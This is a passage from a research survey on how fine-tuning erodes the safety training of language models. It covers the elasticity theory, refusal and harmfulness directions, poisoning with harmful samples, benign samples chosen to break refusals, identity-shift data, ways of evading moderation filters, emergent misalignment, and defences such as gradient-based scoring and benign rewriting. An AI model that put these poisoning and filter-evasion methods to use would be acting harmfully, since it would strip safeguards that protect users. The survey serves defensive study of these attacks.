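Models are trained on far more text in pre-training than in alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this makes alignment temporary by nature. They describe two effects, which they together call elasticity, after a stretched spring. A model tends to keep its pre-trained behaviour (resistance), and an aligned model returns to that behaviour quickly when trained against its alignment (rebound).

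Their theorem treats a model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pre-training data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller disturbance such as a fine-tuning set. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as normalised measures of how badly the model compresses the first two datasets,

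$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \ll 1, \quad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \gg 1.$$

As the disturbance to a model grows, its fit to both the pre-training data and the alignment data gets worse. The fit to the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor roughly proportional to how many times larger the pre-training data is. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

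The theorem applies to a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and uses only the third. It therefore doesn't account for the order of training, which matters a great deal in poisoning experiments. The content of the disturbance also makes no difference in the theorem, as long as it differs from the other two datasets, so the theorem alone does not easily explain why harmful samples do so much more damage than ordinary instructions. The proof also assumes a particular statistical form for the data, which the researchers list as the theory's main limitation.

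Their experiments support rebound more strongly than resistance. To test resistance, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and had each write responses. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training a later version on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse. On the safety dataset the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two sides of each comparison also used different text, so the loss could have been lower only because the earlier version's responses were more predictable.

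To test for rebound, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training began with better safety scores, lost them faster, and ended with worse scores than models with less safe training. The toy model cannot produce this result, because a request that starts with a higher $m$ always keeps a higher $m$ under the same harmful steps. In that model, extra safety training may not help, but it never weakens refusal. If this reversal also occurs in other models, an explanation based only on a thin margin of refusal is incomplete.

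Rebound increased with model size in one series (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and with the amount of pre-training in TinyLlama. The size trend agrees with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models were damaged more in most series.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version helps test whether harmful fine-tuning returns a model to its pre-trained state. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests, while the chat version did so for 88.9% after training on 100 harmful samples. For Gemma the figures were 85.4% and 81.6%, although the base and chat models were slightly different releases. A base model can also score low because it rambles instead of answering, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the idea that the model simply returns to its pre-trained state.

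### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that answers a harmful request may no longer recognize that the request is harmful, or it may recognize this and answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present evidence that a model represents harmfulness and refusal as different directions in its activations. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its internal judgement of the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. They also report that a detector based on the harmfulness signal still works after fine-tuning attacks.

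The signal can persist while the model is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in a response and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart as the marker was placed later in the response. The activations of the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

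Tian and colleagues found that models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones after harmful fine-tuning. They trained three models on 300 harmful samples, after which the models complied with 97.0% to 98.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Before and after this training, they fitted a probe to each layer of each model. A probe here is a simple classifier that tries to tell harmful requests from benign ones by the activations at the end of the prompt. In the late layers, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

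An earlier experiment appears to contradict this. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into three stages: recognising the harmful request, starting the reply in a refusing tone, and completing the refusal. The researchers traced this process in Llama-2-7B-Chat by swapping activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. Information about the harmful words reached the first formatting token after the request at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14. Later layers turned it into a signal to refuse.

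They then attacked the model in two ways, each with only ten samples. The first set paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The second contained no harmful content and taught the model to take on a new identity and introduce itself at the start of every response. The attacks looked alike from outside, with average harm scores of about 4.5 out of 5. Inside, they differed:

| Stage | After harmful samples | After identity samples |
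|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Signal clear in the middle layers, then much weaker after about layer 19 | Signal almost the same as in the original model |
| Starting to refuse | Refusing tokens less likely | Refusing tokens less likely, through partly different components |
| Completing a refusal that the researchers had begun | Often failed | Almost always failed |

The two studies can both be right about recognition, because they used different probes. Leong and colleagues fitted theirs to the original model and applied them unchanged to the attacked ones. Tian and colleagues fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning moved the signal to a different direction, the old probes would miss it but new ones would find it. On this reading, harmful samples change how the upper layers represent the information that a request is harmful, without erasing it, so whatever used to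 turn that information into a refusal no longer detects it. The studies also differ in their models, number of samples and test requests, any of which could account for some of the disagreement.

A probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't recognise harm, because it needs only some consistent difference between two sets of requests, such as vocabulary or phrasing. It may find that difference in activations the model never uses to produce its response. The steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues are better evidence that models use a harmfulness signal, because changing the signal changed the models' behaviour.

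The third stage is hard to explain with the shallow-alignment account. If fine-tuning mainly changed the opening tokens, a model that began with a refusal should finish it. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful code samples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model gave a refusing start a probability of 0.9 or more, but for 22 of those it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. This happened for 83 of the 110 requests overall, which suggests that the damage extended well beyond the first words.

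### Drift during training

Most of these studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights throughout fine-tuning. They first built reference directions in weight space, each starting at the initial model. The "danger" direction points to a copy fine-tuned on harmful data, and the "safety" direction points to a copy given safety training with DPO. Moving the model's weights along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it steadily safer.

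During fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had travelled along each direction. With $\theta_t$ as the weights after $t$ steps and $\hat{V}$ as a direction scaled to length 1, the distance is

$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat{V} \rangle.$$

The main example is Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 samples of ordinary instruction data. The weights moved steadily along two danger directions, built from different harmful datasets, and hardly at all along the safety direction. A safety score based on a reward model fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

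As the distance along the danger directions grew from 0 to 6.0, the score dropped only from 5.0 to 4.0. The score then collapsed, even though the drift had slowed. Wang and colleagues connect this with a safe basin, a region around the aligned weights within which a model tolerates change. The toy model shows the same pattern without a basin. In its first five steps, $m$ falls by 2.4 and the chance of refusal by 0.09. In the next five, $m$ falls by only 1.9, but the chance of refusal falls by 0.34. Any behaviour that depends on a margin through a curve like $\sigma$ will seem stable until the margin is nearly gone.

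A test partway through training on poisoned data could show most refusals intact in a model that is close to losing them.

Fine-tuning on harmful data moves a model along the danger directions almost by definition, because the researchers built those directions from such fine-tuning. The study's finding about harmful samples is therefore less informative than it might seem. Its finding about ordinary data is more informative, but some of the movement may be common to all supervised fine-tuning. The danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the training under study, while the safety direction came from DPO. A third reference direction, built by supervised fine-tuning on refusals, would help rule out this confound.

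### Which explanations fit together

The refusal direction and shallow alignment describe adjacent steps in one process. The direction appears in the activations just before the response begins, and shallow alignment concerns the opening tokens that follow. A change to either could cause a change in the other, and measurements by Leong and colleagues suggest that harmful samples affect both. Sparse safety weights would be part of the same process if they create or read the direction, and comparing the weights with the direction could show whether they do.

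A researcher could find out where harmful samples break this chain by adding the original model's refusal direction back into a poisoned model. If the model then refused and completed its refusals, the later layers would be intact and the damage would lie earlier. If it still complied, or began a refusal and abandoned it, fine-tuning would have changed the later layers as well. The failed completions already suggest that this happened in at least some models.

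Harm recognition needs a similar test on a single model. The test would fit one probe to the original model and another to the poisoned version, then apply both to the poisoned version. This would show whether the harm signal has moved or faded. The 2024 and 2026 studies each did half of this, on different models.

The pre-training account is harder to combine with the others because it explains the loss of refusals as a return to old behaviour, while the others allow for the model learning something new during fine-tuning. Responses that are made to begin with a refusal can help distinguish these explanations. When the base version of Llama-2-7B was made to start with an apology, it continued harmlessly in about 98% of cases. A chat model that had merely returned to its pre-trained state should also have completed such refusals, but according to Leong and colleagues, the chat version often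 abandoned them after training on ten harmful samples. The two results come from different requests and openings, so the comparison needs repeating under the same conditions, ideally with the divergence from the base model measured at every step. If the divergence shrank throughout, that would favour a return to old behaviour. If it shrank and then grew, that would mean the model first lost its alignment and then learned to comply.

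## Safety loss from benign or narrowly harmful data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains no harmful samples. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals from two models with 100 harmful samples. They also trained the same models on three ordinary datasets, with one pass over each. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct is used to train a language model connected to an image encoder to follow instructions about pictures.

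| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |
| 100 harmful samples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |

The figures are again harmfulness rates on 330 harmful requests. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

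Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage than fine-tuning on harmful samples, even with more training. Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, which takes about 400 weight updates in batches of 128. The harmful samples brought the rate to 80.0% in 50 updates, although with a learning rate 2.5 times as high.

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra epochs did not always. The amount of data also matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, its final safety score was 3.8 with 3,000 examples and −0.3 with 50,000.

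Stray harmful samples in ordinary datasets could account for part of this safety loss. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) ran a content classifier on examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of them. At that rate, it would flag about 300 examples in the full dataset, some of them false alarms. But the classifier flagged none of the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier study had identified as especially damaging.

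### Which benign samples do most damage

In that earlier study, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones. Their main score compares gradients, which give the direction in which a training sample pushes the weights. If $z$ is a harmless sample, $z'$ a harmful one, and $\theta'$ the weights after one training step of size $\eta$ on $z$, then

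$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle.$$

The left side is the fall in the loss $\ell$ on the harmful sample. When the two gradients point the same way, training on the harmless sample also makes the harmful answer more likely. The score is the similarity of a sample's gradient to the average gradient of ten harmful samples, minus its similarity to the average gradient of refusals of the same ten requests. A second score, which takes less compute, compares the model's activations at the end of each response.

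To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and measured the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests.

| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Highest activation score | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The model trained on 100 openly harmful samples scored 65.8%, slightly less than the model trained on the best-scoring Alpaca examples. However, about 95% of responses from both models contained no refusal phrases when checked by keyword matching. The models had probably lost refusals to the same degree and differed only in how harmful their answers were.

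Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths. Training on 100 random maths examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 56.3%, and training on 100 random lists gave 39.4%. Reformatting the answers in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This fits the shallow alignment account, since a model that has learned to start its answers with "1." is less likely to start with the apology that usually opens a refusal.

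Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched benign data for outliers, samples that would change the model unusually strongly, without using harmful examples for comparison. They measured this effect by the size of each sample's own gradient. Over 90% of the samples first selected had very short answers. Training on those samples weakened refusals but left the model able to give only terse replies, so the researchers added a term to the selection score that favours longer answers.

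After fine-tuning on 100 outliers from Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harm score of 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for random Dolly examples and 3.55 for harmful samples. Outliers from Alpaca gave a score of 3.47. Replacing just 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples with benign outliers, about 20 samples, also clearly raised the harm score, and the rise was larger with small batches.

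Newer models may be less sensitive to benign training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three newer models on 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, and harm scores on one benchmark reached only 1.04 to 1.59 out of 5. He, Xia and Henderson had found a larger effect on Llama-3-8B, with an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. The studies used different models and training settings, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

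### Scoring samples before training

A provider or customer can use such rankings to inspect or drop risky samples before training. This requires a score that ranks the whole dataset correctly, not just one that finds the hundred worst examples.

Wang and colleagues built a score for this purpose from the "danger" and "safety" directions that they had used to track drift. For each sample $z$, they calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each weight matrix $m$. The score is

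$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|_2},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

A high score means the sample moves the model more towards danger than towards safety. Dividing by the size of the change keeps short answers from dominating the ranking, a problem Guan and colleagues had also encountered.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 samples, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. It did so in one of six combinations with the gradient score of He, Xia and Henderson, and in none with their activation score or the score of Guan and colleagues.

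The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older scores were designed to find small, extreme subsets. Guan and colleagues found that harm peaked at 50 to 100 selected samples and declined as they added more. A simpler method, a reward model that rates the safety of each sample's text, separated the riskiest group from the safest by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 49.9 for the new score, but it usually ranked the groups in between incorrectly.

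Risk scores computed with one model can be used for another. Wang and colleagues ranked samples with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained a 32-billion-parameter one on each group. Attack success rates ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. A provider could therefore score data with a small model before training a large one, although it would still have to compute a gradient for every sample.

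It is less clear whether filtering by score keeps the data useful. He, Xia and Henderson trained a model on either the 100 lowest-ranked problems or 100 random ones from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The attack success rate was 19.4% with the lowest-ranked problems and 41.0% with the random ones, while maths accuracy was 19.2% and 21.0%. But accuracy before training was 18.4%, so neither set taught the model much and the test could hardly have revealed a loss of usefulness. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones, though results varied widely between runs.

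### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to answer requests that it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues investigated whether a model can learn the same change from harmless requests. Aligned models wrongly refuse some harmless requests, for instance because the wording resembles a harmful request's. Fine-tuning on such requests paired with helpful answers trains the model to comply instead of refusing, even though nothing in the data is harmful.

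In a first experiment, the researchers inserted safety-related words into harmless instructions and kept the original answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result.

| Inserted words | Training instructions refused before fine-tuning | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |

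When the words always came at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore them there without becoming less likely to refuse in general. It had no such pattern to learn when the words were scattered. Damage therefore seems to require that the model initially refuses many of the training requests and has no superficial way to tell them apart from other requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

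For their main dataset, the researchers rewrote whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, again keeping the harmless answers. The content classifier flagged none of the examples. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. It refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, about the same as before, so the change mainly affected harmful requests.

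In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attack success rate was 11% when a tenth of the examples were rewritten and 94% when all of them were. Most of the increase came after more than 70% were rewritten, so a contributor who controls a small part of a dataset would probably achieve little this way. The 94% figure exaggerates the harm because it comes from keyword matching, and the average harm score was only 2.47.

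Given this finding, defenders can also check training data by running the aligned model on the requests and counting its refusals. In a further experiment with four versions of the same 100 examples, the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests, and its harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Neither a high nor a low count is conclusive, however. The instructions with words at the end drew many refusals but did little damage. The model refused only 2% of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, so the damage they did in the earlier study probably has another cause.

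### Similarity to the alignment data

The damage may also depend on which examples the developer used for safety alignment. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned their own versions of Llama-2 to vary this data. For each fine-tuning dataset, they picked the most similar alignment examples, the least similar, or a random set, using activations to measure similarity. The table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning for models aligned on 5,000 examples. SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

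| Model | Fine-tuning data | Most similar alignment data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B | 100 harmful samples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B | 100 harmful samples | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. They argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples gives protection that similar data easily disrupts. The evidence is fairly weak. Judging from the percentages, the test used about 300 requests, so chance alone could produce a gap of several points. Even before fine-tuning, the larger models with the most similar alignment data averaged 16.7% harmful responses, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar. Still, five of the six rows show more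 harm with the most similar data than with the least similar.

The amount of alignment data had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 32.3% of requests if it had been aligned on all 7,774 examples, and to 45.3% if it had been aligned on only the 1,000 least similar ones.

This is in some tension with the gradient score of He, Xia and Henderson, under which resemblance to refusals indicates safety. But the two measures differ, since similar gradients mean that training on either sample changes the weights in a similar way, while similar activations may reflect a shared subject or format.

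Hsiung and colleagues suggest that providers keep alignment data private so that attackers cannot imitate it. They also propose that providers maintain several aligned models and fine-tune the one whose alignment data least resembles the customer's data.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrowly harmful data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects while it continues to refuse harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on insecure code could produce broadly misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the code examples, the requests are harmless and only the responses are faulty, so this report does not count them as harmful samples.

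Later work distinguishes a model with emergent misalignment from a jailbroken one. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions become more misaligned. A benchmark of direct requests, such as StrongREJECT, could therefore miss emergent misalignment. Trigger-less poisoning with harmful samples typically makes a model answer such requests, but researchers have not measured whether its answers to open-ended questions stay aligned.

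The same paper describes follow-up experiments that produced emergent misalignment without insecure code, by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one case, the training changed only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment also varies between test questions. They predicted some of this variation from the model's activations on the questions before the narrow fine-tuning, which suggests that the variation depends partly on the original model and not only on the new data.

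### Telling an attack from an accident

A fine-tuned model may refuse less than before because of an attacker, a careless curator or ordinary customisation. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes an aligned model as a tutor for high-school students. The company trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions, and the tutor ends up producing harmful content unrelated to its lessons.

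The size of the drop in safety is not enough to determine whether the fine-tuning data was poisoned. On average, harmful samples do far more damage than benign ones, but the ranges overlap. Fine-tuning on 100 random maths problems gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an attack success rate of 41.0%. In the weaker attack by Hossain and colleagues, with 2% harmful samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of only 0.39. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the models and judges differ, but neither is enough on its own to identify the poisoned dataset.

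In every test that Qi and colleagues ran with benign data, refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. They suggest that the original alignment or pre-training data covered some subjects less well than others. If so, a small amount of poisoned data could also weaken refusals on those subjects first, so an uneven drop would not rule out an attack.

An investigator who has the training data can remove the suspicious samples, fine-tune the original model again with the same settings, and compare the two results over several runs. If the retrained model still refuses harmful requests, the removed samples caused most of the loss. If it loses its refusals anyway, the rest of the data or the training settings were enough to cause it.

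Even this experiment identifies only the samples responsible, not anyone's intent. Harmful samples may come from careless curation, and an attacker may have assembled a dataset that contains none. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could deliberately choose benign data for the damage it does, and Guan and colleagues later showed that such a selection works. To establish intent, an investigator needs records from outside the model, such as those showing who added the samples, where they came from and how that person chose them.

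## Filtering or rewriting data before training

Someone who trains a model on other people's data can try to remove the harmful samples first. The usual way is to run a classifier over the dataset and delete whatever it flags. A newer defence, open-book benign rewriting, has a language model rewrite every sample, even those that look harmless.

### What a moderation filter checks

A moderation filter is a classifier that checks a text against a fixed list of harmful categories. The lists differ among the three common filters used in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026). Meta's Llama Guard labels a text safe or unsafe under a taxonomy of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Google's ShieldGemma gives a separate probability for each of four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard, from the research institute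 Allen AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

Developers also use such classifiers on live conversations, where a slow filter would delay every reply. Cleaning a dataset is less urgent, so *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, suggests using a larger, slower classifier for that task. A small classifier that misses something in live use would miss it in the training data too.

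### Misses and false alarms

The share of harmful samples a filter catches depends heavily on the samples. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 plainly harmful fine-tuning samples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 30% of harmful prompts across 24 benchmarks. Prompts alone give a filter less information than complete training samples with answers.

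In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 caught only 5% of 105 test requests that a model had answered instead of refusing. This weakness may matter less for poisoned training data than it seems. Training on a request probably damages refusals most when the model would have refused that request, and the paper's title suggests that filters catch those requests best.

The filter wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.9% of harmless prompts, depending on the test set. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for a different kind of classifier, which reads a model's activations layer by layer. The rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% over seven harmless datasets, depending on the model. The rate was 2.9% to 6.1% on Alpaca and zero on datasets of code and school maths.

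Suppose that a dataset of 5,000 samples contains 100 harmful ones, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It deletes 90 harmful samples and 147 harmless ones. With $|H|$ as the number of harmful samples and $r$ as the share the filter catches, the number left is

$$(1-r)\,|H| = 0.1 \times 100 = 10.$$

The poisoning rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but ten harmful samples may still be too many. Training on ten harmful samples alone was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten would probably have less effect among thousands of harmless samples, but none of the trigger-less experiments on mixed datasets described above tested a rate that low.

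A provider who sees only how many samples the filter flags may also not realize that someone has poisoned the dataset. In this example, the filter flags 237 samples, or 4.7%, which is within the range of false alarms on Alpaca.

Published work has shown that attackers can evade moderation filters, and *Antibody* (2026), a paper on another defence, cites this work as evidence that filtering alone is inadequate. A provider can respond by examining the dataset as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model investigate eight attacks whose data passed basic moderation, along with five harmless fine-tuning jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only read the training data, and 56.2% when it could also summarise the dataset, run code, and question and test the target model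 before and after fine-tuning.

### What filtering does for the trained model

A filter's detection rate matters only because of its effect on the finished model. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with one of two sets of 100 samples that weaken refusals. The first set paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The second contained nothing openly harmful and taught the model a new identity, like the identity samples that Leong and colleagues used.

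| Samples added | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Identity samples | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

The figures are attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, measured by keyword matching. The original model scored 4% in the first test and 0% in the second, so Llama Guard nearly eliminated the damage from openly harmful samples. Scores from a language model judge follow the same pattern. The second row averages five runs, and the results for the two moderation filters varied so much between runs that their ranking is uncertain.

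The models wrote summaries about as well with filtering as without it. But how well OpenAI's filter protected the models depended on the harmless data. When the researchers replaced the summaries with four other tasks and again added 100 openly harmful samples, the attack success rate after filtering ranged from 52% to 98%.

GradShield, the researchers' own method, judges a sample by how it would change the model instead of by what it says. Its score for a sample $x$ is

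$$\mathrm{FIHS}(x) = \big\langle g(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)),\ \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0) \big\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the sample, $\theta_0$ is the weights before fine-tuning, and $g$ turns a gradient into the update that the training algorithm would make. $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to begin its response to a harmful request with "I" than with "Sure". A response that begins with "I" is usually a refusal. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to $g$, so a high score means training on the sample would make a refusal less likely.

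The method deletes the samples with the highest scores, fine-tunes the model on the rest and tests its safety. If the model fails the test, more samples are deleted and the process is repeated. When 50% of the samples were openly harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. When 90% were openly harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds. Scoring the samples takes about as much computation as one epoch of fine-tuning, and the scores are reliable only if the starting model still refuses harmful requests.

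GradShield is the same kind of method as the risk scores for benign data. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) used a model's internal embeddings, rather than its gradients, to look for harmful samples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *DataShield* that ordinary filters are weakest on data that doesn't look harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that removing samples based on their gradients protected models better than using a language-model judge.

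### How open-book rewriting works

Halloran and Bhatt avoid having to decide which samples are harmful. Their method, open-book benign rewriting, has four steps:

1. An embedding model $\phi$ turns each training sample, and each text in a reference collection assumed to be benign, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each training sample $x$, a search finds the three reference texts $b$ with the highest cosine similarity, $\frac{\phi(x)^\top \phi(b)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(b)\|}$.
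3. A language model receives an instruction $s$, the three texts as writing examples, and the sample. Its output replaces the sample.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten dataset.

The reference texts came from UltraFeedback. The rewriter was told that an attacker had added harmful content, asked for a short rephrasing without malicious intent, and forbidden to refuse. It was an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers had suppressed its refusals by abliteration. Halloran and Bhatt do not explain this choice, but a model with its refusals intact might decline to rewrite the samples that most need it.

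The paper calls the rewriter's input a "training sample" in some places and a "prompt" or "query" in others, so it is unclear whether the rewriter changes the request, the answer or both. If it changed only the request, the harmful answer would stay in the training data.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Halloran and Bhatt prove that rewriting with retrieved texts is more likely to produce a benign result than closed-book rewriting, in which the rewriter sees only the instruction and the sample. They imagine that the rewriter has a hidden state, either benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$). Let $c^+ = [s; b_1; \dots; b_k; x]$ be the context with $k$ retrieved texts and $c^- = [s; x]$ the context without them. Bayes' theorem then gives

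$$\frac{p(B \mid c^+)}{p(M \mid c^+)} = \frac{p(b_{1:k} \mid B)}{p(b_{1:k} \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid c^-)}{p(M \mid c^-)}.$$

The retrieved texts come from a benign collection, so the proof assumes they are more probable under $B$ than under $M$. The first fraction on the right is then greater than 1, so adding the texts raises the odds of the benign state. In a second step, the proof concludes that the output is also more likely to be benign.

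The theorem does not guarantee a minimum improvement. If the odds start at 1 to 1, a first fraction of 4 raises the probability of the benign state from 50% to 80%, but a fraction of 1.01 raises it only to 50.2%.

Some of the proof's assumptions are also doubtful. It assumes that the context affects the output only by shifting the balance between the two states, but a real rewriter can also copy words and ideas from the examples. It also treats the retrieved texts as independent of the sample once the state is known, although the search selects them for their similarity to the sample. For a harmful sample, the search may return texts about the same dangerous subject, which are weaker evidence of a benign state than texts picked at random.

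The second step has a smaller gap. It assumes only that the benign state is at least as likely as the malicious one to produce benign text. This proves that open-book rewriting is no worse than closed-book rewriting, but the theorem claims that it is strictly better. Assuming that the benign state is strictly more likely to produce benign text would close the gap.

### If the benign collection is contaminated

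The theorem's central inequality can fail if harmful texts get into the reference collection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of three retrieved texts are each twice as probable under the benign state, and the third is ten times as probable under the malicious one. If the three are independent, the first fraction is $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, so retrieval lowers the odds of a benign result. Even a very small number of harmful texts could cause this, because a harmful training sample tends to retrieve texts on its own subject.

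Halloran and Bhatt did not test a contaminated collection. The closest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions with retrieved documents in its prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five models harmful questions and found that every model gave the most unsafe responses when one of the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% when a document contained the answer.

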